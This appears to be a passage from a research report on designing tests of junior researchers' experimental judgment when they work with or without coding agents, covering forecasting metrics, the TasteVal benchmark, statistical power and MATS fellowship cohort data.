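Ren and colleagues ran every recipe ten times and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every rival's best run. This gives a very clean answer key but removes most of the close comparisons. Bansal and colleagues used a looser check. They noted that if a change moved the score by less than a quarter of the typical spread for its task, the direction might depend on how the data happened to be split. Every model's accuracy rose when they excluded these changes.

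Two AI models implemented the same 66 ideas to check whether the result depended on who wrote the code, and their results agreed to within that quarter of the spread on 58 of them. Some of the exceptions were ideas that left choices to the implementer, so test items should state the exact settings.

Juniors could also predict a number instead of a winner. The researchers then need to know how accurate a prediction can be, which Jaffe and Sherburn estimated for the experiments in *TasteVal*. They had AI models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each and the results of earlier experiments in the same series. They measured each error relative to the average change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561.

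They also ran 24 of the experiments nine times each to estimate the noise floor, the error that even a perfect forecaster would make because repeated runs of an experiment differ. The estimate was 0.211. The true floor is probably somewhat higher, because they repeated the training and scoring but didn't have anyone write the code again.

These figures make a raw error easier to interpret:

skill = (baseline error − junior's error) / (baseline error − noise floor)

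A junior with an error of 0.45 would have a skill of (0.608 − 0.45) / (0.608 − 0.211) = 0.40, or 40% of the possible improvement. The best AI models have achieved about half of it.

The choice of experiment also affects which skill the test measures. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the forecaster sees the first fifth of a real training run, along with its settings and code, and predicts the rest. A score of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it is perfect. On smooth curves of a model's error during training, the best AI model scored 0.66, while a program that extended the curve without knowing anything about the experiment scored 0.62. A junior could do well on those curves by drawing a sensible line. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best AI model scored 0.43 and the program scored 0.13,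 so these curves would better test whether someone understands the experiment.

The researchers could control difficulty by grouping pairs of methods according to whether the gap in their results is about one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on the benchmark, as *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) does. A pilot could try all three levels and keep a mix on which juniors beat chance but still make plenty of mistakes.

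Finally, the results should be unpublished, because someone who remembers a paper isn't predicting its results. If the agent and hands-on arms have read different numbers of papers, the test would partly measure that difference. Wen and colleagues threw out three answers because the expert had already read about both methods, but people also learn of results from talks and colleagues. Published papers rarely recommend a method that lost, so a test-taker may only have to recognise which method the paper was promoting. A fellowship could use experiments from its earlier cohorts, including abandoned ones, although somebody would have to rerun them.

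### Knowing when a prediction is worth trusting

Experts may be better at knowing when they can predict a result than at predicting it. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and gave them to specialists in each subfield. The specialists got about 20% right. They also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The AI models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome.

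The specialists' overall accuracy was so low that they can't have given the top rating to more than about a quarter of the questions. Some of the pattern may also come from the mix of multiple-choice, written and numerical questions, since an exact number is obviously hard to guess. Even so, this kind of self-knowledge would help a junior decide which results to take for granted and which to check.

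A test can capture it by asking for probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines for a single yes-or-no question as:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability of "yes", and *y* is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. A person's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives as the reference point for an uninformed forecaster.

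Suppose three juniors each predict the results of ten experiments and get seven right. They differ only in the probability they assign to the outcomes they predict.

| Stated probability | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (barely leaning) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |

All three have the same accuracy, but the second has the best Brier score because they give 70% confidence and are right 70% of the time. The third scores worse than someone who answers 50% to every question. In a real project, that junior would probably skip checks they needed.

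*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also warns that rare events barely affect the average score. In its example, half the questions are coin flips and half concern events that happen 5% of the time. Predicting all the rare events perfectly improves the average score only from about 0.149 to 0.125. This is another reason to balance the outcomes.

The AI agents in Kanke's study scored 0.192 (lower is better) when they forecast whether their own experiments would meet preset thresholds. Using the success rate seen on the other papers as the forecast for every experiment would have scored 0.240, so the agents did about 20% better than that baseline.

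### How small a difference the test could detect

Take a version with 100 yes-or-no items, on which juniors average about 60%. Two things spread out their scores. Juniors differ in real ability, say with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each person's score also contains luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. Together they give:

√(5² + 4.9²) = 7.0 points

With 60 people in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 7.0 × √(2/60), or 1.28 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.6 points, at the usual 5% threshold. The table gives the corresponding difference for other study sizes.

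| Items per person | 30 people per arm | 60 people per arm | 120 people per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.2 points | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.1 points | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 200 | 4.4 points | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 400 | 4.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |

Extra items help less and less, because they reduce the effect of luck on scores but not the real differences between people. Wen and colleagues' experts spent nine minutes on each pair, and at that pace 100 items would take 15 hours. The items would have to be short enough to answer in about three minutes each, which would still mean five hours of testing, preferably over two days.

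A difference of 3.6 points is large, at about 0.7 standard deviations of true ability. The invented fellowship had an effect of 0.3, which would be 1.5 points on this test. Detecting that would take about 340 people per arm, compared with 175 for a perfectly reliable test, because only about half of the variation in these scores reflects real differences in ability. Testing everyone at the start on a separate set of items and adjusting for those scores would lower the detectable difference from 3.6 to about 3.1 points, if people kept roughly the same ranking over the three months.

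A test that can compare two arms may still be far too noisy to rank individuals. With 50 questions, luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If Ren and colleagues' ten researchers had all been equally good, the highest score would still have been around 62% on average, not far below the actual top score of 66%.

### Checking the test against experienced researchers

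If the test measures taste, people known for good research judgment should score higher on it than beginners. The researchers should check this before the fellowship starts. With the figures above, testing about 31 seniors and 31 juniors would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The size of the gap also helps in interpreting the later result. If years of research experience add only 5 points, nobody should expect three months with or without an agent to make a difference of 3.6 points.

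One group of seniors should help choose the items and a different group should take the finished test. Keeping the items on which seniors did well and then reporting those same scores would repeat the mistake of picking the best experts by their scores on the same pairs. Even with separate groups, the selection will tend to remove results that surprised everyone, and predicting those may be a large part of good taste. Some surprising items should probably stay in and be scored separately.

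Senior researchers may not predict results better than juniors. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found that academic experts' rank and citations did not correlate with how accurately they forecast the effects of 15 ways of motivating people in a simple task. According to the earlier version of the paper (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017), online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes under different payments or messages. The 208 experts knew the results of three payment schemes and forecast the rest. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Experts came closer to the actual numbers than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness.

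People who forecast one treatment well tended to forecast the others well too, especially among the non-experts, so the test did measure a stable difference in skill between people, though that skill didn't come with seniority. The task was also artificial, and DellaVigna and Pope suggest that experts might have more of an advantage where detailed knowledge of a setting matters, as it arguably does in machine learning experiments.

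If a fellowship's seniors predict results no better than its juniors, either the items don't measure taste or the seniors were the wrong comparison group. A professor who hasn't run an experiment in five years may well predict less accurately than a doctoral student who runs ten a week. It would be better to recruit people with a recent record of successful experiments, and to check whether those who predict well also choose experiments well. If neither comparison shows a relationship, the researchers should drop the prediction test as a measure of taste, however reliable its scores are.

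### The value of experiments that nobody can predict

A more basic objection to using prediction as a test of taste is that good researchers run experiments because they don't know what will happen. An experiment with a 50% chance of success provides one bit of information on average, while one with a 90% chance provides less than half a bit. A test full of predictable experiments might therefore reward juniors for predicting the results of experiments that researchers with taste wouldn't run.

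Jaffe and Sherburn argue that prediction makes such choices possible. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can skip it and use the computing time on one that is still uncertain. Kanke similarly argues that research agents waste their budget if they propose experiments with obvious outcomes or are confidently wrong about what will happen. On this view, a junior should be able to give some outcomes a 90% chance and others a 50% chance, and those outcomes should occur about 90% and 50% of the time. This is called calibration, and a Brier score partly rewards it.

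When the aim is a higher score on a task, predicting results accurately leads directly to better choices. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if predictions and outcomes follow a normal distribution, picking the idea with the highest predicted gain achieves, on average, √*R*² of the best idea's gain. Opus 5.5 has an *R*² of 0.49, which corresponds to 70% of the best idea's gain.

Most research has a less definite aim, and calibration alone can't identify a good experiment. The outcome of a coin toss is highly uncertain, for example, but nobody learns from it. A fuller test would also ask juniors to choose among experiments, and Kanke's study shows how to score such choices. Each AI agent proposed and ranked five experiments, and a separate system then attempted all 415. Running only the top-ranked experiments would not have shown whether the agents had ranked better ones lower.

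In 38% of cases, the agents' top-ranked experiment was the one AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well, so the ranking may have added nothing. Top-ranked experiments also met their thresholds more often than bottom-ranked ones (47% against 29%), which suggests that the agents favoured safe experiments. A test for juniors should show the options in random order, so that a habit of picking the first option isn't mistaken for a considered choice.

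Kanke had AI models judge the value of each experiment, and suggests that a later study could give human researchers a fixed budget to allocate. If people judged the value instead, the disagreements in *TASTE* would return. The test could avoid this by using questions that a larger study has since settled. For example, a junior might read that a model's test accuracy rose by 4 points after a change to its training data, and that the cause was a real improvement, leaked test questions or ordinary variation between runs. They could choose two of five checks, see the results, and then give a probability for each explanation. The researchers would have run all five checks beforehand, so they could score the answer whichever two the junior chose.

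One of the checks should be to repeat the original run. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest people on the *TasteVal* tasks measured the spread between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that spread. The AI model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A junior who has spent three months reading an agent's reports may have picked up the same habit, and this kind of item would reveal it.

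## Giving everyone the same problems and the same coding agent

Besides predicting results, a junior has to decide what to try next, recognise when an improvement is just noise and give up on ideas that aren't working. It is hard to judge these skills from the projects fellows complete, because fellows work on different projects and a poor result may mean that the project was hard.

Randomisation would even this out if agents didn't affect which projects people attempt, but they probably do. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their work with its model Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. One senior engineer said the tools made junior engineers "more bold with the types of projects they will take on". Much of the extra work was easy, though, such as building dashboards and tidying up code. Some developers in METR's second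 trial also reported using agents to attempt different kinds of tasks that suited the AI's strengths. So the agent arm's projects could be harder or easier than the hands-on arm's.

Either shift can mislead. In this invented example, agents lead people to attempt harder projects:

| | Hands-on arm | Agent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on easier projects | 70 | 75 |
| Average score on harder projects | 50 | 55 |
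| Share of fellows with a harder project | 20% | 70% |
| Average score overall | 66 | 61 |

The agent arm does 5 points better on each kind of project but 5 points worse overall. Comparing only the easier projects wouldn't reliably fix this, because the 30% of the agent arm who chose one may be the least confident fellows, while almost everybody in the hands-on arm chose one.

Fellows should still pick their own projects during the programme, since agents may help people learn by letting them attempt harder ones. But the test of what they have learned should use the same problems for everyone.

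### How TasteVal separates judgment from coding

Jaffe and Sherburn built *TasteVal* around eight fixed machine learning problems and had the same coding agent do the programming for every participant, human or AI. They keep the problems secret but published an example that they didn't use. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error in predicting new text. Each language counts equally, although the pool contains over a hundred times as much Chinese as Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share, repeating the Zulu text as needed, and provides a baseline for later experiments.

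The researcher describes each experiment in words and never sees the code. The coding agent, which runs on Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a chip used for AI) and reports the numbers. It is not allowed to interpret them or suggest what to do next. If a description leaves out something important, the researcher has to rewrite it. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

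During the attempt, researchers see their score on one set of data, but their final score comes from a hidden set. Someone who mistakes a lucky run for progress may therefore submit a worse solution than one they already had.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, after 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each problem became the expert baseline.

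The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert baseline needs to reach a score / GPU hours the researcher needs to reach the same score

A GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how many GPU hours each took to reach the worse of the two final scores. In their example, the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 GPU hours. A model first reaches 1 after 20 GPU hours and eventually gets to 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2, and the further improvement to 1.5 doesn't affect it.

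When the researcher does worse than the expert, the multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the researcher's final score, divided by the researcher's total time. If a junior finishes with a score of 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 0.6 after 6 hours, the junior's multiplier is 6/40 = 0.15.

The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 GPU hours to match what the best experts achieved in 40. Its lead in final results was much smaller, with an improvement over a naive solution that was 14% larger than the experts'. A fellowship would have to supervise this test too, so that juniors couldn't ask such a model for advice.

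The human experts typically changed one thing per experiment, and the strongest of them started by measuring the spread between runs. The AI model Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs together, and rarely cancelled an experiment unless the code had a bug. The best human attempts included about 49 proposed experiments each, compared with 24 for Fable 5.1.

A fellowship could record whether its juniors have these habits, but it shouldn't score juniors on the habits alone. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed the habits in the transcripts they reviewed but didn't test whether the habits improved results. Fable 5.1 mostly lacked them and still had a multiplier of 1.7, although the interval of 0.75 to 3.7 is too wide to show that it beat the experts.

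### Shortening the tasks

The average expert attempt cost $9,123, so 120 attempts would cost about $1.1 million. Most of that is pay, at $119 an hour for a median of 67 hours' work. Computing adds only $100 per attempt, for 40 hours of chip time at $2.50 an hour. Making the tasks much shorter and giving them to fellows whose time the programme already funds would cut the cost.

Jaffe and Sherburn checked how stopping every attempt early would have changed the models' ranking. With 10 GPU hours, the order was nearly the same (a rank correlation of at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order), and with 5 hours the correlation was still 0.94. This is encouraging, but the models ranged from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, whose multipliers differ by a factor of about 85. Fellows will be much more alike, so a shorter test could easily change their order.

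Stopping early would also leave juniors with few decisions to make. At the pace of the best human attempts, 5 GPU hours allow about six experiments. Problems with smaller experiments, such as ten-minute training runs, would be better because a junior could run about eight in half a day. A full test day could then include two problems and about 16 experiments.

The coding agent would cost more than the GPUs. When Opus 4.8 acted as the researcher, model use cost $190 per attempt for about 23 experiments, or roughly $8 each. That includes the cost of running the AI researcher itself, which a human researcher wouldn't need. At that rate, a test day with 16 experiments and 5 GPU hours would cost about $145 per person, or $17,000 for 120 people. Each fellow would also lose a day of research every time they took the test.

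The problems also take time to build. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours on each of theirs, so four would take about 120 hours, before any piloting. Shorter problems might take less time, but a pilot is essential, because a problem that every junior solves, or that none can start, won't help the researchers compare the two arms.

### Why one problem per person is too few

People who do well on one problem often do badly on another. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, gave 186 pupils aged about 10 to 12 three science investigations: measuring how much water paper towels absorb, working out the circuits hidden in a box, and finding out which surroundings woodlice-like bugs prefer. Most of the measurement error came from which investigation a pupil did. Some of it may have been day-to-day variation if each pupil did each investigation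 only once, but either way a single attempt was a poor guide to ability.

Medical schools have the same problem. In one common exam, students move between short stations, each with a different clinical task. According to a review, *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*, most estimates of these exams' reliability fall between 0.5 and 0.6, probably because students' performance varies from station to station. The exams usually need to last at least four hours to be reliable. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing tests of clinical reasoning, recommends sampling many cases because solving one case doesn't reliably predict solving the next.

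The Spearman–Brown formula applies to problems as well as to raters. Suppose juniors' scores on any two problems correlate at 0.3, which is a guess until someone runs a pilot. The table shows how large a true effect of *d* = 0.3 would appear, and how many people each arm would need for an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Problems per person | Reliability | Measured *d* | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
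| 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 580 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 380 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 280 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 225 |

These figures are a reason to use many short problems instead of one long one. But in an hour, nobody has time to follow a result with a better experiment, the skill that *TasteVal* measures and a prediction test can't. Two half-day problems seem a reasonable compromise. With 60 people in each arm, a study using them could detect only a large effect, so a fellowship shouldn't rely on them alone.

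### Balancing the problems and scoring them fairly

Everyone should get new problems at the end of the fellowship, because otherwise the test would partly measure how well they remember the old ones. The new problems may be harder, though, which would look like a lack of progress. One way around this is to build four problems and divide each arm at random into four equal groups:

| Group within each arm | At the start | At the end |
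|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then B | C, then D |
| 2 | B, then A | D, then C |
| 3 | C, then D | A, then B |
| 4 | D, then C | B, then A |

Nobody sees the same problem twice. Each problem appears equally often in the morning and the afternoon, at the start and at the end, and in both arms. Unusually hard problems and afternoon tiredness therefore lower both arms' averages by about the same amount.

The compute multiplier is a poor score for juniors. It can't distinguish between people who finish below the expert's first submission. If that submission came after 2 GPU hours and scored 0.5, then juniors who finish on 0.4 and 0.1 after 40 hours both get 2/40 = 0.05. It is simpler to give everyone the same budget and compare each final score with those of other juniors on the same problem:

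relative score = (junior's score − average on that problem) / standard deviation on that problem

Suppose juniors average 40 on problem A with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 on problem B with a standard deviation of 20. A junior who scores 50 on A has a relative score of 1, while a junior who scores 70 on B has a relative score of 0.5, despite the higher raw score. The averages and standard deviations should come from the initial tests, with both arms pooled. Recalculating them at the end would keep the gap between the arms but hide any progress both arms had made.

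The drawback of this rotation is that a fellow who worked on problem A in the first week may describe it to a friend who gets it three months later. If that seems likely, the researchers should write new problems for the final test. They could still compare the two arms, but they would no longer know how much either had improved.

### An advantage for people used to agents

Fellows in the agent arm will have spent three months describing experiments to an agent, which they must do again in this test. They could score higher because they write clearer instructions, even if their taste is no better.

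*TasteVal* provides some evidence that the format takes practice. An AI monitor checked every description and sent back those that broke the rules. Of the rejections human experts received, 75% were for leaving out necessary detail. Rejections per proposal were 69% lower in the last 10 GPU hours than in the first 10, though some of that drop may have come from later experiments being variations on earlier ones and so easier to describe. Still, a half-day test would fall entirely within the period when experts were making most of these mistakes.

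Working with AI may also be a skill of its own. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people and found that the ability to solve problems with AI was distinct from the ability to solve them alone, after accounting for problem difficulty. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI but no better alone.

The evidence from coding is more reassuring. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. Sessions in which the user seemed a novice at the task ended in a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. These figures compare similar tasks, because experts may choose different ones. Professional background mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, every large occupation had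 a success rate within seven percentage points of that of software workers. But a model rated each user's expertise from the transcript of the same session, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. And although the comparison of occupations shows that people can direct an agent without a coding background, it doesn't show that practice with agents doesn't help.

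The researchers can reduce this advantage by giving both arms practice sessions before each test. Jaffe and Sherburn's published example would make a good practice problem, since it can't be used in the real test. They could also have each fellow describe a series of finished experimental designs to the agent until both arms get nearly all their descriptions accepted. If the agent arm still does much better at that exercise, some of its lead on the main test probably comes from the format.

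Rejected descriptions shouldn't use up chip time, and they didn't in *TasteVal*, but in a half-day test they would still use up the junior's time. A form with spaces for the data, the comparison and the measure would prevent some rejections. But it would also remind juniors to include a comparison, and part of the test's purpose is to find out whether they do so without a reminder. A junior who doesn't name a baseline may have designed the experiment badly, not just described it badly. It would be better to leave the form out and report the number of rejections in each arm alongside the scores.

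The format could also put the hands-on arm at a disadvantage by hiding the code. If months of debugging have taught these juniors to spot a faulty data pipeline, they can't use that skill on code they never see. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 4.8 both ways and found a multiplier of 0.84 when it worked through the separate coding agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself. The ratio between the two could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.67, and nobody made the same comparison with people.

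Letting juniors read the code would make their scores depend on programming skill again. The researchers could instead plant an error that shows up in the results. For example, a fault in the data loading might make two different training sets produce exactly the same result. A junior with good judgment should find that suspicious and ask for a check. Everyone would need to know beforehand that reports may contain errors, and both arms would have to get the same errors.

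### Problems without a clean score

Every *TasteVal* problem comes with a fast and accurate measure of progress, which most research lacks. Someone studying whether a model deceives its users first has to decide what to count as deception, and a poor choice can ruin the project even if they run the experiments well.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this difficulty by rewriting four of their problems. They told the AI researcher that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and removed the practice data that would have shown this. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts never tried these versions, so the lower figures don't show how the models compare with people when neither is told how the score is calculated.

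The models' behavior is more useful for designing a test. Both almost always built their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0 often searched for public data that resembled its prediction of the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Juniors could differ in the same way, and a test that supplies the score would not detect that difference.

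A fellowship could hide the score on problems B and D and show it on A and C. Under the rotation above, every junior would then get one problem with a hidden score and one with a visible score on each test day. Hiding the score adds luck, because a junior might guess the hidden measure correctly for bad reasons. The description should therefore make the goal clear enough that a careful person could build a reasonable measure of it. The researchers should also report results for hidden-score and visible-score problems separately, since an average could obscure the fact that juniors in one arm do well only when someone else has defined success.

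Good scores on these problems also don't require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify the experts' final solutions. The model classified 72% as new combinations of published methods, 20% as tuned versions of existing recipes, 8% as changes to a method's structure, and none as having a wholly new component. That may be acceptable for juniors, who mostly need to learn to use existing methods well, but if the two arms tied on this test, one could still have become more inventive than the other.

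### What happens to the choice of problem

A test that gives everyone the same problem can't measure how well they choose one, as Jaffe and Sherburn say of *TasteVal*. Skill at design may be a poor substitute, because a study by Hall and Myers (2026), *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, suggests that someone can become much better at designing studies without becoming better at deciding what to study. Hall and Myers asked 19 AI models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. The newest models usually won on research design but mostly lost on the value of the question, though the second result is less certain because the human graders didn't agree consistently about which questions were better.

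Giving everyone the same problems also hides any effect of agents on ambition, because juniors who became bolder would show it in the problems they chose. A fellowship should therefore record the projects its fellows propose for themselves, before they start work and again at the end, and ask raters who don't know which arm each fellow is in to judge difficulty and importance separately. Those ratings will be noisy, for the reasons *TASTE* exposed, but they are the only part of this design that could detect a change in ambition.

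## Comparing cohorts of fellows in AI safety programmes

Fellowships already hold applications, test scores and ratings for hundreds of juniors, and using these records would cost far less than running a trial. The records can help researchers plan a trial, but they can't show how coding agents affect taste, because the people being compared differ in too many other ways.

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship for people entering AI safety research. For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort so far. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project. Twelve weeks at 40 hours a week is 480 hours, the same as in the invented fellowship. About 75% of fellows then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS (2026), so researchers could test most fellows again much later. In autumn 2026, MATS added a third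 yearly cohort.

The Anthropic Fellows Program, which produced *TASTE*, is similar but lasts four months. Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 people and by late 2026 counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025. The program's recruitment pages give summary outcomes, such as the share of fellows who published, but no data on individual applicants.

### Admission to MATS and what it predicts

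The most detailed evidence on admissions is a set of 31 short analyses of internal data from MATS (2026), generated on 10 May 2026. They name no author, but someone at MATS or working for it almost certainly produced them, because they use applicants' records and mentors' ratings and recommend changes to the next admission round. An AI agent probably did much of the work, since the pages refer to "project memory" and include a log of bugs.

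The written conclusions need checking against the tables. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports in its text that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree grew, but its table shows the share falling from 44% to 35%. The tables are the safer guide, though bugs could affect them too. The author caught one in time that would have emptied the column recording which applicants mentors wanted.

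In summer 2026, a language model screened the applications and then scored applicants' research, technical and soft skills. The best scorers could apply to streams, each run by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and the streams ranked the people they wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

| Stage | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
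| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached review by streams | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |

MATS had no mentor ratings for its tenth cohort when the analysis appeared, because the programme had not finished. For earlier cohorts, MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on a coding test with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses the application data as a whole.

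| Cohort | Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one on the coding test | Correlation of coding test with mentors' ratings | Variation in ratings explained by application data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9 | 78% | 0.02 | 26% |

Even the last column probably overstates how much of the variation the application data explain. The models for cohorts 8 and 9 seem to use nine pieces of information about each of 55 to 67 fellows, and nine random numbers per fellow would explain about 15% of the variation by chance. The model for cohort 7 seems to use five pieces of information, and chance could account for all of the 8% it explains.

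The coding test can hide a real benefit of programming skill because only admitted fellows have ratings. A weak programmer usually needs some other strength to get in, so the weak programmers who are admitted will tend to be better at other things. The test therefore doesn't establish that programming skill is irrelevant to research, though that conclusion would suit BlueDot. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, similarly found that the factors used to select emergency medicine residents did not correlate with their performance as interns.

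Mentors' ratings don't measure research taste separately from other qualities. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and alignment with the programme's mission, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores (MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*).

MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025. Of the 123 who replied, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with giving them professional connections. Those who replied were probably more engaged and successful than those who didn't. The survey results also group research skill with technical skill, which a study of agents has to separate. Some respondents came from the earliest cohorts, before today's agents existed.

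### Earlier cohorts against later ones

Coding agents improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, so later cohorts presumably delegated more of their work. Comparing them with earlier cohorts estimates the combined effect of everything that changed in the meantime. The ratings in MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* show how easily this could mislead:

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating out of 10 | Share rated 8 or higher |
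|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The rise in these ratings from cohort 8 to cohort 9 isn't small, although the accompanying text describes them as remarkably stable. The quartiles suggest a standard deviation of about 1 point, which makes the rise about *d* = 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Someone who believed agents help could easily attribute the rise to them.

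MATS also added a central review of applications in cohort 9, so that cohort's fellows may have been better when they arrived. MATS selects its mentors for each programme, so some of the raters were different. The same mentor's standards may also shift. Getting a complicated experiment working in three weeks might have impressed a mentor in 2024, but a mentor who has since watched agents do this in an afternoon will expect more.

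The applicant pool and computing budget changed too. Completed applications rose from 878 for cohort 7 to 2,210 for cohort 10. The computing budget was about $4,000 a month in summer 2026 and $8,000 that autumn, and for winter 2027 MATS offers technical fellows up to $16,000. A larger budget lets fellows run more experiments whether or not an agent writes the code.

Other outcomes are even harder to compare. The average score for fellows' research plans fell from 79.8 in cohort 8 to 2.8 in cohort 9 because MATS changed the scoring system. Among alumni whose last cohort was the sixth, 62% had published something, against 14% for the ninth, but the first group had had about two years to publish and the second about six months. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that over 80% of past fellows had produced papers, and on the later page that over 65% have published. These figures are also hard to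 compare, because newer fellows have had less time and producing a paper isn't quite the same as publishing one.

A method called difference-in-differences tries to remove changes that affected everyone. It needs a comparison group that went through the same changes but had little use for coding agents, such as fellows working on policy:

estimated effect = change among empirical fellows − change among policy fellows

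Suppose both groups take the same test of judgment in two successive cohorts. The empirical fellows' average rises from 60 to 66 and the policy fellows' from 50 to 54. The estimated effect of agents is 6 − 4 = 2 points. The empirical fellows' higher starting average doesn't affect this estimate, because only the changes enter the calculation.

The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally without agents. That is hard to believe at MATS, because the computing budget for technical fellows doubled between autumn 2026 and winter 2027 while the budget for non-technical fellows stayed at up to $8,000. The method would count any benefit from the extra computing as an effect of agents. Policy fellows also use AI to read and write, so AI affects the comparison group too.

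The estimate would also be imprecise. With 90 empirical and 30 policy fellows in each cohort and a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to 8 points.

### Mentors who encourage agents

Comparing fellows within one cohort avoids most of these changes over time. A programme could ask its mentors whether they encourage fellows to use agents, then compare their fellows' scores on a common test. This would estimate the effect of working with one kind of mentor rather than another, and the mentors would differ in more than their attitudes to agents.

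Mentors and fellows also choose each other, since MATS bases its offers on both sides' rankings. Interpretability streams (which study how models work internally) put a lot of weight on mathematics, while AI control streams (which study how to keep untrustworthy models from causing harm) favour software engineering and soft skills. For summer 2026, one mentor describes fast execution as highly important, and another wants philosophical and mathematical depth. If the first mentor encourages fellows to use AI agents and the second doesn't, their fellows would have differed before they started.

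Fellows also get different amounts of practice in choosing problems. In one cybersecurity stream the mentors assign the project's direction, while in other streams fellows can pitch their own ideas. If mentors who encourage the use of agents also leave more choices to their fellows, those fellows might develop better taste because of that practice rather than the agents. Mentors' ratings can't serve as the outcome, because mentors who encourage agents may have different standards from those who don't.

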